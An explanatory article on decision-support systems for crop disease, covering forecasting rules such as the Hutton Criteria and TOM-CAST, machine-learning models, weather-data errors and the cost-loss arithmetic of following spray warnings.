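# Decision-support systems for crop disease: what farmers gain and what can go wrong when they rely on automated advice

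## What is a decision-support system for crop disease, and which decisions does it inform?

A decision-support system (DSS) for crop disease is a tool that uses data on weather, crop and disease to estimate risk or recommend an action. The farmer still makes the decision. Some systems are computer models that run on weather-station data. Others are phone apps that identify a disease from a photograph, or chatbots that answer spoken questions. Most of the advice is about pesticides, which for disease are usually fungicides. In *IPM Decisions Platform*, Ramsden, Nordskog and colleagues (2025) describe a European website that hosts many of these tools. They think the tools should "assist (not replace)" experienced crop managers.

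Potato late blight shows why a farmer might want a decision-support system. It is caused by *Phytophthora infestans*, the fungus-like microbe behind the Irish famine of the 1840s, which can destroy entire fields within days in weather that favours it, according to *Late Blight in Potatoes*, a Government of Manitoba guide for growers. *Predicting Daily Aerobiological Risk Level of Potato Late Blight* (2023) reports that the first visible symptoms appear three to four days after infection, and new spores soon after. Most of the fungicides that growers use are protectants, which have to be on the plant before the spores germinate, so the farmer has to decide whether to spray before infection occurs.

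A needless spray costs a grower less than a missed one. *Advances in Variable Rate Technology Application in Potato in The Netherlands* (2018) bases its cost analysis on €383 of fungicide per hectare. Dutch growers spray 10 to 15 times a season, so each spray costs roughly €25 to €40 per hectare, before fuel and labour. Missing a spray can mean losing the crop. In a teaching simulation from the American Phytopathological Society, an unsprayed crop loses 39% of its potential yield to blight on leaves and tubers, and the farm finishes the season at a loss. Although these losses are simulated rather than measured, they help explain why growers lean towards spraying.

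### What an epidemic needs, and what a fungicide can do

An epidemic needs a pathogen, a susceptible crop and suitable weather at the same time. The ideal weather for late blight is a night of 10–16 °C with light rain, fog or heavy dew, followed by a humid day of 13–16 °C. An infection period is a time when the pathogen can infect the crop. *Earlier occurrence and increased explanatory power of climate for the first incidence* (2017) explains that the severity of an epidemic also depends on the crop variety and on the local strains of the pathogen, some of which are more aggressive or resist particular fungicides.

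Weather is the easiest of these to measure from a distance, and most late blight systems rely on it. *Infection Efficiency of Four Phytophthora infestans Clonal Lineages* (2015) describes the lack of information on airborne spores as the major constraint of these systems, because without it they can overestimate or underestimate the risk. For example, a system may overestimate the risk when the weather favours blight but there is no blight in the district.

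Some fungicides need more precise timing than others. A protectant forms a barrier against infection, while a curative product can stop an infection shortly after it starts. In 2009 and 2010, researchers tested both types on Bintje, a susceptible potato variety, by spraying at different times before and after they infected the plants. They report in *Active Ingredient and Application Timing Determine the Efficacy of Fungicides* that the protectants cyazofamid and mancozeb worked only over a narrow range of timings, and best when sprayed one day before infection. A curative mixture of propamocarb and cymoxanil worked over a wider range. A forecast that arrives a day late is therefore a bigger problem for a grower using a protectant than for one using a curative product.

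The traditional way round the whole problem is calendar spraying: fungicide at fixed intervals or growth stages, whatever the disease risk. It takes no forecasting, and it keeps the crop covered. It also takes a lot of fungicide. The Scottish Government's *Pesticide usage in Scotland* records an average of 10.3 fungicide applications on potatoes grown for eating in 2024 and 8.9 on seed potatoes, and where growers gave a reason it was nearly always blight. (The survey doesn't separate calendar sprays from sprays that followed a warning, so some of those growers may well have been using a DSS.)

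The number of sprays a crop needs can vary a great deal between years. Sander Uwland, who works for the pesticide maker Bayer, told the Dutch trade outlet Boerenbusiness that growers in one dry, calm season needed only a third as many sprays as the year before. Growers following a calendar drawn up for the previous year would have wasted most of their sprays. The 2025 review *Pathogenicity and virulence of Phytophthora infestans* describes a shift towards adjusting the interval between sprays to the risk of disease, from under 7 days when disease pressure is high to 14 days when conditions are less favourable to the disease.

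### Four decisions, not one

"Should I spray?" bundles together several questions, and few systems answer all of them.

The first decision is whether to treat. A system needs an action threshold, the level of risk or observed disease at which it advises treatment. For some diseases, the threshold can be an amount of disease that a person can count. Ramsden and colleagues describe simplified tools for wheat and barley from Crop Protection Online, a Danish service. The user enters the variety's resistance, the growth stage and the percentage of plants showing infection (the incidence), and gets back a risk forecast with guidance. For late blight, the Government of Manitoba tells growers that there is "no economic threshold", meaning no level of visible disease that they can safely let build up before treating. A system therefore has to base its threshold for late blight on forecast risk. Manitoba's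 growers usually start spraying when plants are 15–30 cm tall or when a weather model indicates a high risk of infection.

A DSS also helps growers decide when to spray first and how long to wait before each later spray. *Late blight fungicide table*, from the European network of blight specialists EuroBlight, notes that growers may lengthen the intervals when disease pressure is low, and that in some countries they spray in response to national warnings or a DSS. The limits on the product's approved label still apply.

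Farmers also have to choose a product and a dose, which a weather model alone can't determine. The EuroBlight table rates products separately for blight on leaves and on tubers, and a rating can fall where resistant strains are common. In the Dutch analysis, sensors measured how much leaf and stem stood in each part of the field and the sprayer matched the dose to it, for an assumed fungicide saving of 22%. Counting sprays would miss this saving, so researchers often use the treatment frequency index (TFI), which divides the amount of pesticide applied by its standard dose. Ten half-dose sprays, for example, give a TFI of 5.

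The last question is whether something else would work instead of a pesticide. Integrated pest management (IPM), which European Union law on sustainable pesticide use promotes, puts prevention and monitoring first and uses pesticides only as needed. For late blight, prevention means planting healthy seed tubers, keeping heaps of discarded potatoes away from the field and not irrigating at night. Ramsden and colleagues split the work into two steps, first reducing the need for pesticides and then treating according to the reduced need. Their platform serves the second step. Two tools for the first step, from the EU-funded project BEST4SOIL, compare how well crops and varieties withstand soil-borne pests but make no forecasts. Growing disease-resistant varieties, which is part of the first step, also increases what a farmer gains from a DSS, presumably because the farmer can skip more sprays.

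A tool can get one of these decisions right and still give advice the farmer can't use. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan maize grower whose chat app correctly identifies fall armyworm, a caterpillar pest, but recommends a chemical she can't afford.

### Four kinds of system

Weather-based warnings use temperature, humidity and rainfall data, often hourly, and sometimes field details such as the growth stage and past sprays. They give a risk level for a place and a period, occasionally with a recommendation. Software does the whole calculation, using infection rules or a more elaborate model. The user has to enter the field details correctly and decide what to do. This is the only one of the four kinds designed to give warning before infection.

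Photo diagnosis starts from a plant that already looks sick. For a disease like late blight, that is too late for a protectant to save the spotted leaf, though it may still save the rest of the field. *Detecting and managing crop pests and diseases with AI*, published by the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, explains how the best-known app, Plantix, works. The farmer uploads a picture, an image-recognition model compares its visual patterns with those it learned from a large labelled collection, and the app returns a diagnosis with management options in the farmer's language. This process is fully automatic, but it relies on earlier work by the company's crop scientists, who labelled the training images by crop and disease. The management advice draws on research from ICRISAT, an international crop research institute. The app is free to farmers, and Plantix earns its money from businesses,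 partly by showing an advertiser's product at the moment of diagnosis.

Phone messages backed by agronomists are the least automated kind of advice, though they are often labelled "digital advice" like the others. In India's Kisan Sarathi service, a farmer's question goes to a human expert, who replies in a local language. IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026), a news agency article based on government figures, reports 4,767 scientists in the network. By contrast, GEOPOTATO, a late blight service in Bangladesh, sends alerts that start from a disease model. A text message may therefore come from a person or from software. The distinction affects how to read the evidence, because many studies of digital advice tested human experts at the end of a phone line, and good results from those studies don't carry over to chatbots.

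Chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a type of AI trained on large amounts of text to produce answers in ordinary language. The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) describes how this works in MahaVISTAAR, a chatbot of the Indian state of Maharashtra. A farmer asks a question by voice or text, and the software translates it if necessary, searches sources such as research institutes and the national agriculture department, and returns a short answer that shows where the information came from. Searching a chosen collection for relevant passages is called retrieval. FarmerChat, from the nonprofit Digital Green, also uses retrieval and accepts photographs as well, according to ISDM's *Ask, and they receive*. In these chatbots, the software writes the advice itself. Agricultural experts give feedback that improves FarmerChat over time, according to IndiaAI, an Indian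 government programme, but this is not the same as an agronomist approving each answer before it is sent.

The categories are starting to overlap. Kerala's KATHIR platform, which the state is still rolling out, combines weather alerts, photo diagnosis and a chat assistant.

### From infection rules to chatbots

The first rules for forecasting late blight, from the first half of the twentieth century, identified combinations of temperature and moisture that made an outbreak likely. *Potato Late Blight Outbreak* (2024) dates the forecasting model BLITECAST to 1975 and the first of a line of simulation models, by Fry and colleagues, to 1981; the Swiss system PhytoPRE later combined a forecasting model with decision rules. In the 1990s, British researchers developed insect forecasts that farmers ran in desktop software called MORPH. Norway's VIPS has issued warnings for areas around its weather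 stations for more than 20 years. The IPM Decisions platform, which opened in September 2022, gathered tools from several countries on one free website, including old MORPH models. Plantix grew out of farmers' questions about what was wrong with their crops, which its founders kept hearing while doing doctoral research in Brazil in 2013. According to the Rockefeller Foundation, Digital Green first gave its chatbot to more than 5,000 extension workers, the field staff of India's public advisory services, in mid-2023. In its 2026 budget, the Indian government announced a national AI adviser, Bharat-VISTAAR.

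### How many farmers use them

Many farmers have nobody else to ask. Pethe puts the ratio of public extension agents to farmers at about 1 to 1,150 in India and 1 to 5,000 in Kenya. These numbers are rough, since GSMA's figure for Kenya is one officer per 1,093 farms. Pesticide dealers fill part of the gap, but they profit from what they recommend. An app is also cheap to run. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* puts the yearly cost per farmer at 33 rupees for FarmerChat and up to 3,300 rupees for advice in person.

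The reach of these services looks enormous until one checks what each figure counts. Besides the services above, the table includes FarmRise, a farm advice app from Bayer (2026), and Virtual Agronomist, an AI tool on WhatsApp that appears in the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*

| Service | Figure | What it counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plantix | 40 million | Downloads | Plantix |
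| Plantix | 8 million | Active users in a year | Plantix |
| Kisan Sarathi | 29.5 million | Registered farmers | IANS, from the government |
| FarmRise | Over 5 million | Registered farmers | Bayer |
| MahaVISTAAR | Over 3 million | Downloads | World Bank |
| FarmerChat | 1 million | Installs | Rockefeller Foundation, quoting Digital Green |
| Virtual Agronomist | Over 350,000 | Plots of land | World Bank |

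Only one row in the table gives the number of people who actually used the tool. Even for Plantix, the sources disagree. GSMA reports 135 million downloads, more than three times the company's own number, while ICRISAT's *Plant protection application app* reports both more than 45 million users on Google's app store and a monthly average of 1.2 million. The company reports 200,000 farmers a week.

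Kisan Sarathi has the widest gap between registration and use. Its 29.5 million registered farmers sent 1.92 million queries between July 2021 and June 2026, about one for every 15 farmers. Nearly all the farmers signed up in person at a local farm science centre, and only 21,517 used the mobile app to register.

The 1 million users reported for FarmerChat are probably installs. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) claimed over 1 million users in February, and Rural Voice reported the app passing the same mark in August, but the head of Digital Green's Indian arm speaks of 1 million installs. The 140 million in the title of NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* is best read as an intended audience, because NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, estimates that the country has 110 million land-owning farmers.

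Kisan e-Mitra, another Indian government chatbot, has resolved 8.2 million queries, but they were about a benefit payment, not crop disease. For Europe, Ramsden and colleagues report no user numbers for their platform, but a companion catalogue lists 79 separate DSS.

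## How does a system turn weather and field records into a disease warning?

In a weather-based system, an infection model estimates risk from weather data and any field records, such as the crop's variety. When the estimate reaches the action threshold, the farmer gets a warning. *Decision support systems and resistant cultivars to significantly reduce fungicide use* (Vandermoere, Eeckhout and Vanhaverbeke, 2026) describes a current Belgian late blight service that combines a disease model with local forecasts and measurements and information on crop growth and fungicide properties.

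Some services only warn of risky weather, while others also give spray dates. Britain's Blightwatch emails or texts growers when the weather in their postcode district favours late blight, but leaves them to decide when to spray. The Dutch system Prophy recommends the first spray when the plants are 15 cm tall, or up to ten days later for resistant varieties, according to Dancey (2018) in *Development and Implementation of a New National Warning System*. It then assumes that a spray protects a susceptible variety for eight days and a more resistant one for up to three days longer. Rain, fast crop growth or weather that favours blight can shorten this period.

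### Two humid days: the Hutton Criteria

Blightwatch has used the Hutton Criteria since 2017. Under this rule, it gives a warning when the temperature stays at 10 °C or above for two days in a row and each day has at least six hours of relative humidity at 90% or more. (Relative humidity is the water vapour in the air as a percentage of the most it can hold at that temperature.) The older rule, the Smith Period, dates from the 1950s and has the same temperature limit but requires 11 humid hours a day.

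Here is an invented week in a potato-growing district:

| Day | Minimum temperature | Hours at 90% humidity or more | Hutton Criteria | Smith Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11 °C | 7 | Day counts | No |
| Tuesday | 12 °C | 8 | **Warning** | No |
| Wednesday | 9 °C | 12 | No | No |
| Thursday | 11 °C | 5 | No | No |
| Friday | 10 °C | 12 | Day counts | Day counts |
| Saturday | 12 °C | 11 | **Warning** | **Warning** |
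| Sunday | 13 °C | 6 | **Warning** | No |

The Hutton Criteria give three warnings, compared with one from the Smith Period. A grower using the older Smith rule would get no warning until Saturday, four days after the first Hutton warning. Wednesday is as humid as Friday but one degree too cold, so neither rule counts it. Ignoring days that just miss a threshold is the main weakness of yes/no rules. Smith partly dealt with this by adding a "near miss" category for periods in which one of the two days had 10 humid hours instead of 11.

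Dancey checked the Smith Period against more than 2,000 British blight outbreaks from 2003 to 2014. In each climatic district, about 20% of outbreaks had no Smith Period in the 28 days before the report, a generous window. The James Hutton Institute, the research centre that developed the new criteria, says the rule also worked better in some parts of the country than in others.

Dancey's laboratory experiments suggested that the problem was the humidity limit rather than the temperature limit. Many growers had suspected the temperature limit because newer strains of blight seemed to infect crops in colder weather, and the pesticide company Syngenta had lowered it to 8 °C in its own warning service in 2015. Dancey found very little infection below 10 °C, but cutting the humid spell from 11 hours to six reduced infection by only about 11%. Earlier experiments by Chapman had found a much steeper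 drop, from 93% infection after ten humid hours to 35% after six. The laboratory evidence for a six-hour limit is therefore mixed, and the outbreak records matter more.

Dancey compared possible rules on those records using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Smith Period scored 0.686 and the Hutton Criteria 0.973, but the test favoured rules that gave more warnings. Two rules that relaxed both the temperature and the humidity limits scored even higher, at 0.994 and 0.999. Dancey rejected them because they gave alerts on 24% and 31% of the days before outbreaks, compared with 16% for the Hutton Criteria and 7% for the Smith Period, and seemed to be detecting ordinary British weather. The Hutton Criteria, by contrast, gave more alerts in bad blight years and fewer in quiet ones.

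Farmers Weekly's *Potato growers to benefit from better blight forecasts* reports a smaller improvement, from 41% to 69%. These figures are probably the shares of past outbreaks that followed an alert, measured over a window shorter than 28 days.

### Adding up points: TOM-CAST

The Hutton Criteria use only the last two days of weather, but other rules add up risk over weeks. One of the best known is TOM-CAST, which times fungicide sprays on tomatoes. It grew out of FAST, which Madden, Pennypacker and MacNab designed for early blight, a fungal disease that strips tomato plants of their leaves (*FAST, a Forecast System for Alternaria solani on Tomato*, 1978). FAST had one model for dew and another for rain. According to a guide from Michigan State University, TOM-CAST, which dates from 1985, dropped the rain model and kept two inputs, the number of hours the leaves were wet and the average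 temperature during those hours.

Each day gets 0 to 4 points, called disease severity values. The name is misleading because the points measure the weather and can be assigned without inspecting the plants. The table below, from Madden and colleagues, shows the hours of leaf wetness needed for each score.

| Average temperature while wet | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
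| 13–17 °C | 0–6 h | 7–15 h | 16–20 h | 21+ h | – |
| 18–20 °C | 0–3 h | 4–8 h | 9–15 h | 16–22 h | 23+ h |
| 21–25 °C | 0–2 h | 3–5 h | 6–12 h | 13–20 h | 21+ h |
| 26–29 °C | 0–3 h | 4–8 h | 9–15 h | 16–22 h | 23+ h |

Suppose a tomato field has collected 12 points since its last spray, and the next five days look like this:

| Day | Temperature while wet | Hours of wetness | Points | Running total |
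|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 °C | 10 | 1 | 13 |
| Tuesday | 19 °C | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Wednesday | 23 °C | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Thursday | 23 °C | 14 | 3 | 19 |
| Friday | 24 °C | 2 | 0 | 19 |

Monday and Tuesday have the same hours of wetness, but Tuesday scores twice as many points because it is warmer. If the threshold is 15 points, the grower sprays on Tuesday and the count goes back to zero. If the threshold is 20, the grower still hasn't sprayed by Friday.

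Both thresholds are realistic. FAST recommended the first spray at 35 points, provided the plants had been in the field for at least five weeks. Researchers testing TOM-CAST in New Jersey found that waiting for 35 points failed to control disease in some years. They settled on 25 points for the first spray and 15 to 20 for each later one, according to SARE's *Working Toward Implementation of a Disease Forecasting System for Fresh Market Tomatoes*, a report from a US sustainable farming programme. For blackmold, a different tomato disease, UC IPM's *Models*, a University of California guide, gives 12 points for susceptible varieties and 18 for resistant ones. It recommends testing a model for at least a season before using it somewhere new.

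Even a good model can fail if its spray threshold is set badly. In the original FAST trial, Madden and colleagues tested one version with high spray thresholds. It recommended only one spray, very late in the season, and disease reached 59%, about the same as the 61% on untreated plants. The right threshold also depends on how much a wasted spray costs compared with a missed epidemic.

Potato growers use similar rules. The threshold for preventive sprays against early blight is 300 P-Days, which are units of warmth that add up over the season. In August 2025, the University of Wisconsin-Madison (2025) reported that potato fields across the state had passed this threshold and were gaining 55 to 65 P-Days a week.

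### Twenty humid hours: septoria in wheat

Septoria tritici blotch (septoria) is a fungal disease of wheat leaves. Farmers can't reliably decide when to spray by looking at the crop. In *Validation of risk models for control of leaf blotch diseases in wheat*, Jørgensen, Matzen and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work showing that the amount of septoria visible while the stem is growing is a poor predictor of the damage that follows. Visible disease at flowering is a better guide, but by then it is too late to change when to spray.

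Danish researchers therefore developed a humidity model, which recommends a fungicide after 20 humid hours in a row. An hour counts as humid if any one of these is true:

- relative humidity is at least 85%
- the leaves are wet for more than 30 minutes
- more than 0.2 mm of rain falls.

The model, which does not use temperature, starts counting when the wheat stem begins to lengthen, though it would rarely recommend a spray until slightly later. After a spray, it treats the crop as protected for ten days and then starts counting again.

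Suppose rain starts at 6 pm, the leaves stay wet overnight and the air stays humid until 2 pm the next day. That makes 20 hours, so the model recommends a spray. If the leaves dry out and humidity falls to 84% between 4 and 5 am, the run splits into ten hours and nine hours, and the model doesn't recommend one. With TOM-CAST, losing an hour of wetness lowers the score by at most one point.

The Danish service Crop Protection Online has an older septoria rule that counts days with more than 1 mm of rain. It recommends treating susceptible varieties after four such days. For more resistant varieties, it starts counting later and requires five days. Jørgensen and colleagues tested this rule and the humidity model in five countries. In 2019, each recommended 41 treatments in total, but often in different places. In Norway, the rain rule recommended an average of 1.8 treatments per trial and the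 humidity model 0.5.

### Life-cycle models and machine learning

The rules so far are empirical, meaning they link weather to disease without modelling the biology in between. They are easy to run and easy to check by hand, but *Assessing the Interplay between Weather and Septoria Leaf Blotch Severity*, a study of wheat in Luxembourg, warns that such models often work only in the area where researchers calibrated them.

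Mechanistic models instead simulate the pathogen's life cycle. *Forecasting severe grape downy mildew attacks using machine learning* (Chen, Brun and colleagues, 2020) describes this cycle for grapevine downy mildew. The pathogen survives the winter as tough spores in infected leaves on the vineyard floor. In spring these germinate and release swimming spores, which rain splashes onto young leaves, flowers and grapes. The spores enter through the plant's breathing pores, and symptoms appear after seven to ten days. The infected tissue then produces new spores, which wind and rain carry to the rest of the vineyard.

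A mechanistic model has an equation for each of these steps. In a very simplified version, the number of new infections on a given day would be:

*mature winter spores × share that germinate × share that rain splashes onto the vine × share that infect it*

The weather determines each share. Without rain, the third share is zero and so is the forecast, however warm and humid the day. Growers can also use a model like this to work out when to look for symptoms. If it estimates that infection happened on 1 May, symptoms should appear between 8 and 11 May. If they don't, something in the model is probably wrong.

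The drawback is that someone has to estimate every number in the chain, and the errors multiply. If all four numbers in the example are 20% too high, the forecast is about double the true figure.

Some commercial potato systems also work this way. Dancey describes Plant-Plus, a Dutch system that models how late blight spores form, spread, germinate and infect the crop. It also estimates how much of the crop is unprotected because new leaves have grown since the last spray or rain and sunlight have worn the fungicide away. It calculates the risk for each hour by multiplying the number of spores by how long they can infect and by the amount of unprotected crop. Two neighbouring fields can therefore get different advice after the same wet night, whereas a district-wide rule like the Hutton Criteria would give both the same advice.

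Machine learning models find patterns in past records instead of using equations for the biology. Chen and colleagues used 153 records of untreated vine rows around Bordeaux from 2010 to 2018. They trained several models to predict whether a vineyard would end the season with more downy mildew than the regional median. The inputs were the average temperature and rainfall for each month from March to June, and the week when the disease first affected more than 1% of the vines.

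The best model used gradient boosting, a method that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. The researchers tested it on one year at a time after training it on the other eight. This matters because vineyards share much of their weather in any given year, so a test that mixed the years would have been too easy. The model reached an AUC of 0.86 for the share of leaves infected, and the best models for the other measures of disease scored between 0.78 and 0.85. (These scores aren't comparable with the ones for the Hutton Criteria, which come from a different kind of test.)

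The date when disease first appeared was more useful in the models than the weather. But for 95 of the 153 records, the inspections hadn't established that date, so the researchers estimated it with a method that used rainfall from March to June. These estimated dates therefore partly reflect the weather, which makes the comparison less clear.

The full model also needs weather data for the whole of June, and half the vineyards didn't show disease until early to mid-June or later. The model can help identify which vineyards are heading for a bad season, but growers can't use it in May to decide whether to spray before the next rain.

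### Where the weather data come from

All these models need weather data, which can come from the farmer's own station, a weather service's grid or a forecast. The farmer's own station is closest to the crop, but the New Jersey researchers concluded that buying and maintaining one would cost most growers too much. Gridded data cover everywhere by estimating the weather for each square on a map, but the squares in the Bordeaux study were 8 km wide, which can hide a lot of local variation. In New Jersey's hilly, wooded farmland, the number of sprays TOM-CAST recommended in 1997 ranged from four to eight across six weather sites within about 1,000 square kilometres.

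A Hutton warning needs two full days of suitable weather, so a system that used only past measurements would often issue it too late for a protectant fungicide to work. Blightwatch therefore uses the forecast for the next 24 hours. This gives the grower time to act but adds the risk that the forecast is wrong.

Many farmers can now choose the source of their weather data. The Danish humidity model, for instance, can run on gridded data for the farm's postcode or on data from the farmer's own weather station, according to Aarhus University's *Risk models may reduce the use of fungicides against septoria*.

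The IPM Decisions platform is designed to find and combine weather data for the user. According to Ramsden and colleagues, its weather service has hourly data for squares 1 to 7 km wide across Europe and a ranked list of sources for each region. When a farmer enters a location, the service takes what data it can from the highest-ranked source and fills any gaps from the next ones on the list. A model may therefore get its rainfall data from one source and its humidity data from another. Farmers can also connect their own weather stations if they have certain makes.

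The platform then passes the weather data to the disease models, together with details from the farmer such as the sowing date, growth stage and past sprays. Some models run entirely on the platform, while others send back a simple risk level with a link to the full service. The results appear on one dashboard, where the farmer can compare models from different countries for the same disease. The dashboard also warns when weather data are missing. The field details are default values until the farmer changes them, and these defaults may not fit the field.

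Four insect models on the platform need soil temperature forecasts, but there is no free source for these, so the models use five-year averages from a small number of sites. They would still use those averages in an unusually warm spring.

The platform doesn't require proof that a model works everywhere it is available. Ramsden and colleagues say that few models meet their "gold standard" of testing over many sites and seasons, with published results for the countries where farmers use the models. They advise farmers to find out whether a model is reliable on their own land before relying on it for large areas.

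### Leaf wetness and small errors in humidity

Leaf wetness is the hardest input to get. Public weather services rarely provide it, and Dancey notes that sensors for it have no common standard and usually need calibrating on site. It is also difficult to calculate properly. One physical model needs wind speed above the crop, air temperature, humidity, the radiation reaching the crop and the temperature among the leaves.

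When the IPM Decisions platform has no measurements of leaf wetness, it estimates them. It either counts any hour with relative humidity above 88% as wet or uses a neural network that takes in humidity, rainfall, temperature and wind speed. The 88% rule is easy to apply, but a small difference in humidity can change an hour from dry to wet. On a night at 23 °C, a sixth hour above 88% raises the TOM-CAST score from one point to two.

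The invented potato week shows how much this kind of error can matter. If the humidity sensor reads three percentage points too low, it records 90% only when the real humidity is 93%, so the system counts fewer humid hours. If it reads three points too high, the system counts more. In the table, each error changes the count by an assumed two hours a day, and the temperatures stay the same.

| Humid hours recorded | Accurate sensor | Reads 3 points low | Reads 3 points high |
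|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Tuesday | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| Wednesday (too cold) | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Thursday | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| Friday | 12 | 10 | 14 |
| Saturday | 11 | 9 | 13 |
| Sunday | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| **Hutton warnings** | Tue, Sat, Sun | Sat | Tue, Fri, Sat, Sun |
| **Smith warnings** | Sat | None | Sat |

If the sensor reads low, the grower misses Tuesday's warning and gets none until Saturday. If it reads high, the grower gets an extra warning on Friday. Under the Smith Period, a low reading removes the only warning. Temperature errors can also disrupt warnings. Friday's minimum is exactly 10 °C, so if the thermometer read half a degree too low, Saturday's Hutton warning would come on Sunday instead.

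I chose these numbers to sit close to the limits, so a typical week would change less.

Field comparisons suggest that the way weather is measured has a varying effect on the number of warnings. At a farm in eastern Scotland in 2017, Dancey found that every station on the farm gave more Hutton alerts than Blightwatch did for the same district, and that sensors 1 m above the ground gave more than sensors at 2.5 m. The differences were too small to rule out chance. Averaging the same readings over three hours instead of one also increased the number of alerts.

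SARE reports that in New Jersey, a commercial weather service's estimates of leaf wetness differed from on-site readings by about 20% on average. The resulting TOM-CAST schedules differed by an average of two sprays a year, out of about eight. The researchers thought this was acceptable, partly because TOM-CAST groups the hours of wetness into broad bands, so many errors don't change the points it assigns for the day.

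## How reliable must a warning be before following it pays?

A badly calibrated sensor can cause a false warning or a missed one, and disease models make mistakes even with perfect weather data. Whether a farmer should follow a system depends on how often it is wrong, what each kind of mistake costs and how common the disease is. Plant pathologists borrowed much of the arithmetic for weighing these factors from medicine, where doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests.

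### When a spray pays for itself

Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to spray once against a disease that may or may not become a damaging epidemic. The decision depends on four numbers:

- *p*, the chance of a damaging epidemic
- *L*, the loss per hectare if the epidemic comes and the farmer hasn't sprayed
- *e*, the share of that loss that a spray prevents
- *C*, the cost of spraying one hectare.

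Without a spray, the average cost is *p × L*. With a spray, the farmer pays *C* whatever happens and still loses the part of the crop that the spray can't save, so the average cost is *C + p × L × (1 − e)*. The second figure is lower than the first when:

*p × L × e > C*

A spray pays when the loss it prevents, on average, is more than it costs. Dividing both sides by *L × e* gives *C ÷ (L × e)*, the lowest chance of an epidemic at which spraying makes sense.

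In an invented example, a spray costs €40 per hectare, an untreated epidemic costs €400 per hectare, and a spray prevents 80% of that loss. Spraying breaks even when the probability of an epidemic is 40 ÷ (400 × 0.8), or 12.5%. At that probability, seven sprays in eight are unnecessary on average, but the eighth saves €320, which covers the cost of all eight.

The example treats the season as a single decision. A potato grower makes a similar decision every week or so, and a later spray can sometimes limit the damage from a skipped one.

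### How a warning changes the odds

A system can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning that is not followed by damaging disease, and a missed epidemic is damaging disease that comes without a warning. Sensitivity is the share of damaging epidemics that the system warns of. Specificity is the share of harmless seasons in which it gives no warning.

Suppose that epidemics come in 20% of seasons, and that the system has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Over 100 seasons, this is what happens on average:

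| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging epidemic | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No damaging epidemic | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

The system catches 90% of epidemics, but most of its warnings are false alarms. The chance of an epidemic is 18 in 42 (about 43%) after a warning and 2 in 58 (about 3%) without one. The first figure is well above the 12.5% threshold and the second is well below it, so spraying pays only after a warning.

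Bayes's rule gives the same answer without the table. Yuen and Mila, in *Are Bayesian approaches useful in plant pathology?*, write it in terms of odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

*odds after the forecast = odds before × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio for a warning is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.9 ÷ 0.3, or 3. For no warning, it is (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or one seventh. The odds before the forecast are 20 to 80, or one quarter. A warning triples them to three quarters, which is a probability of 43%.

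Yuen and Hughes (2002), in *Bayesian analysis of plant disease prediction*, proposed judging forecasting systems by how much their predictions change the probability of disease. Hughes, McRoberts and Burnett (2015), in *Information Graphs for Binary Predictors*, likewise treated yes/no warnings as evidence for updating that probability.

A farmer who never sprays loses €400 per hectare in each of the 20 epidemics in 100 seasons, an average of €80 per season. A farmer who always sprays pays €40 every season and still loses €80 in each epidemic, which averages €56. A farmer who follows the system pays for 42 sprays (€1,680), loses €80 in each of the 18 epidemics with a warning (€1,440) and loses €400 in each of the two without one (€800). That comes to €3,920 over 100 seasons, or €39.20 per season.

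Following the system is therefore €16.80 per hectare cheaper than always spraying, and that is the most the farmer should pay for the subscription, the weather data and the time it takes to use them. Always spraying is the right comparison because a farmer without the system would do better to spray every season than never to spray. Comparing the system with never spraying would overstate its value, at €40.80 per hectare.

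### The same system where disease is more common

Now suppose the farmer moves to a wetter region where epidemics come in 60% of seasons. The costs, sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

| | Epidemics in 20% of seasons | Epidemics in 60% of seasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic after a warning | 43% | 82% |
| Chance of an epidemic without a warning | 3% | 18% |
| Average cost of never spraying | €80 | €240 |
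| Average cost of always spraying | €56 | €88 |
| Average cost of following the system | €39.20 | €93.60 |

In the wetter region, the farmer loses money by following the system. Even without a warning, the chance of an epidemic is about 18%, which is above the threshold, so the farmer should spray anyway. With these numbers, the system pays only where epidemics occur in about 5% to 50% of seasons. Below that range, even a warning doesn't justify spraying.

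The risk of disease after a warning, or without one, depends on how common the disease is. Hughes, Reed and McRoberts (2020), in *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts*, use published data on a predictor with a sensitivity of 0.833 and a specificity of 0.844. They apply it to places with different levels of disease. Where 5% of crops have damaging disease, the predictor's likelihood ratios imply a risk of 22% after a warning and 1% without one. Where 36% do, the figures are 75% and 10%. Where 85% do, they are 97% and 53%, and hardly any farmer would skip a spray at a risk of 53%.

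A forecast for a rare but destructive disease can be more useful than Yuen and Mila imply. They are pessimistic about forecasts for both rare and common diseases because even a predictor with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 would only raise a 10% risk to 50%, or lower a 90% risk to 50%, and they are not sure this would help. But the cost-loss rule suggests that when sprays are cheap compared with the possible loss, only the rise is enough to change the decision.

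They also describe a predictor that helped so little that a farmer could have ignored it and lost very little. It was for eyespot, a fungal disease of wheat stems, and the data covered 58 cases, of which 41 justified treatment. The predictor recommended treatment in 28 of those 41 and in 10 of the other 17. Treatment was therefore justified in 74% of the cases where the predictor recommended it and 65% of the cases where it didn't, compared with 71% overall.

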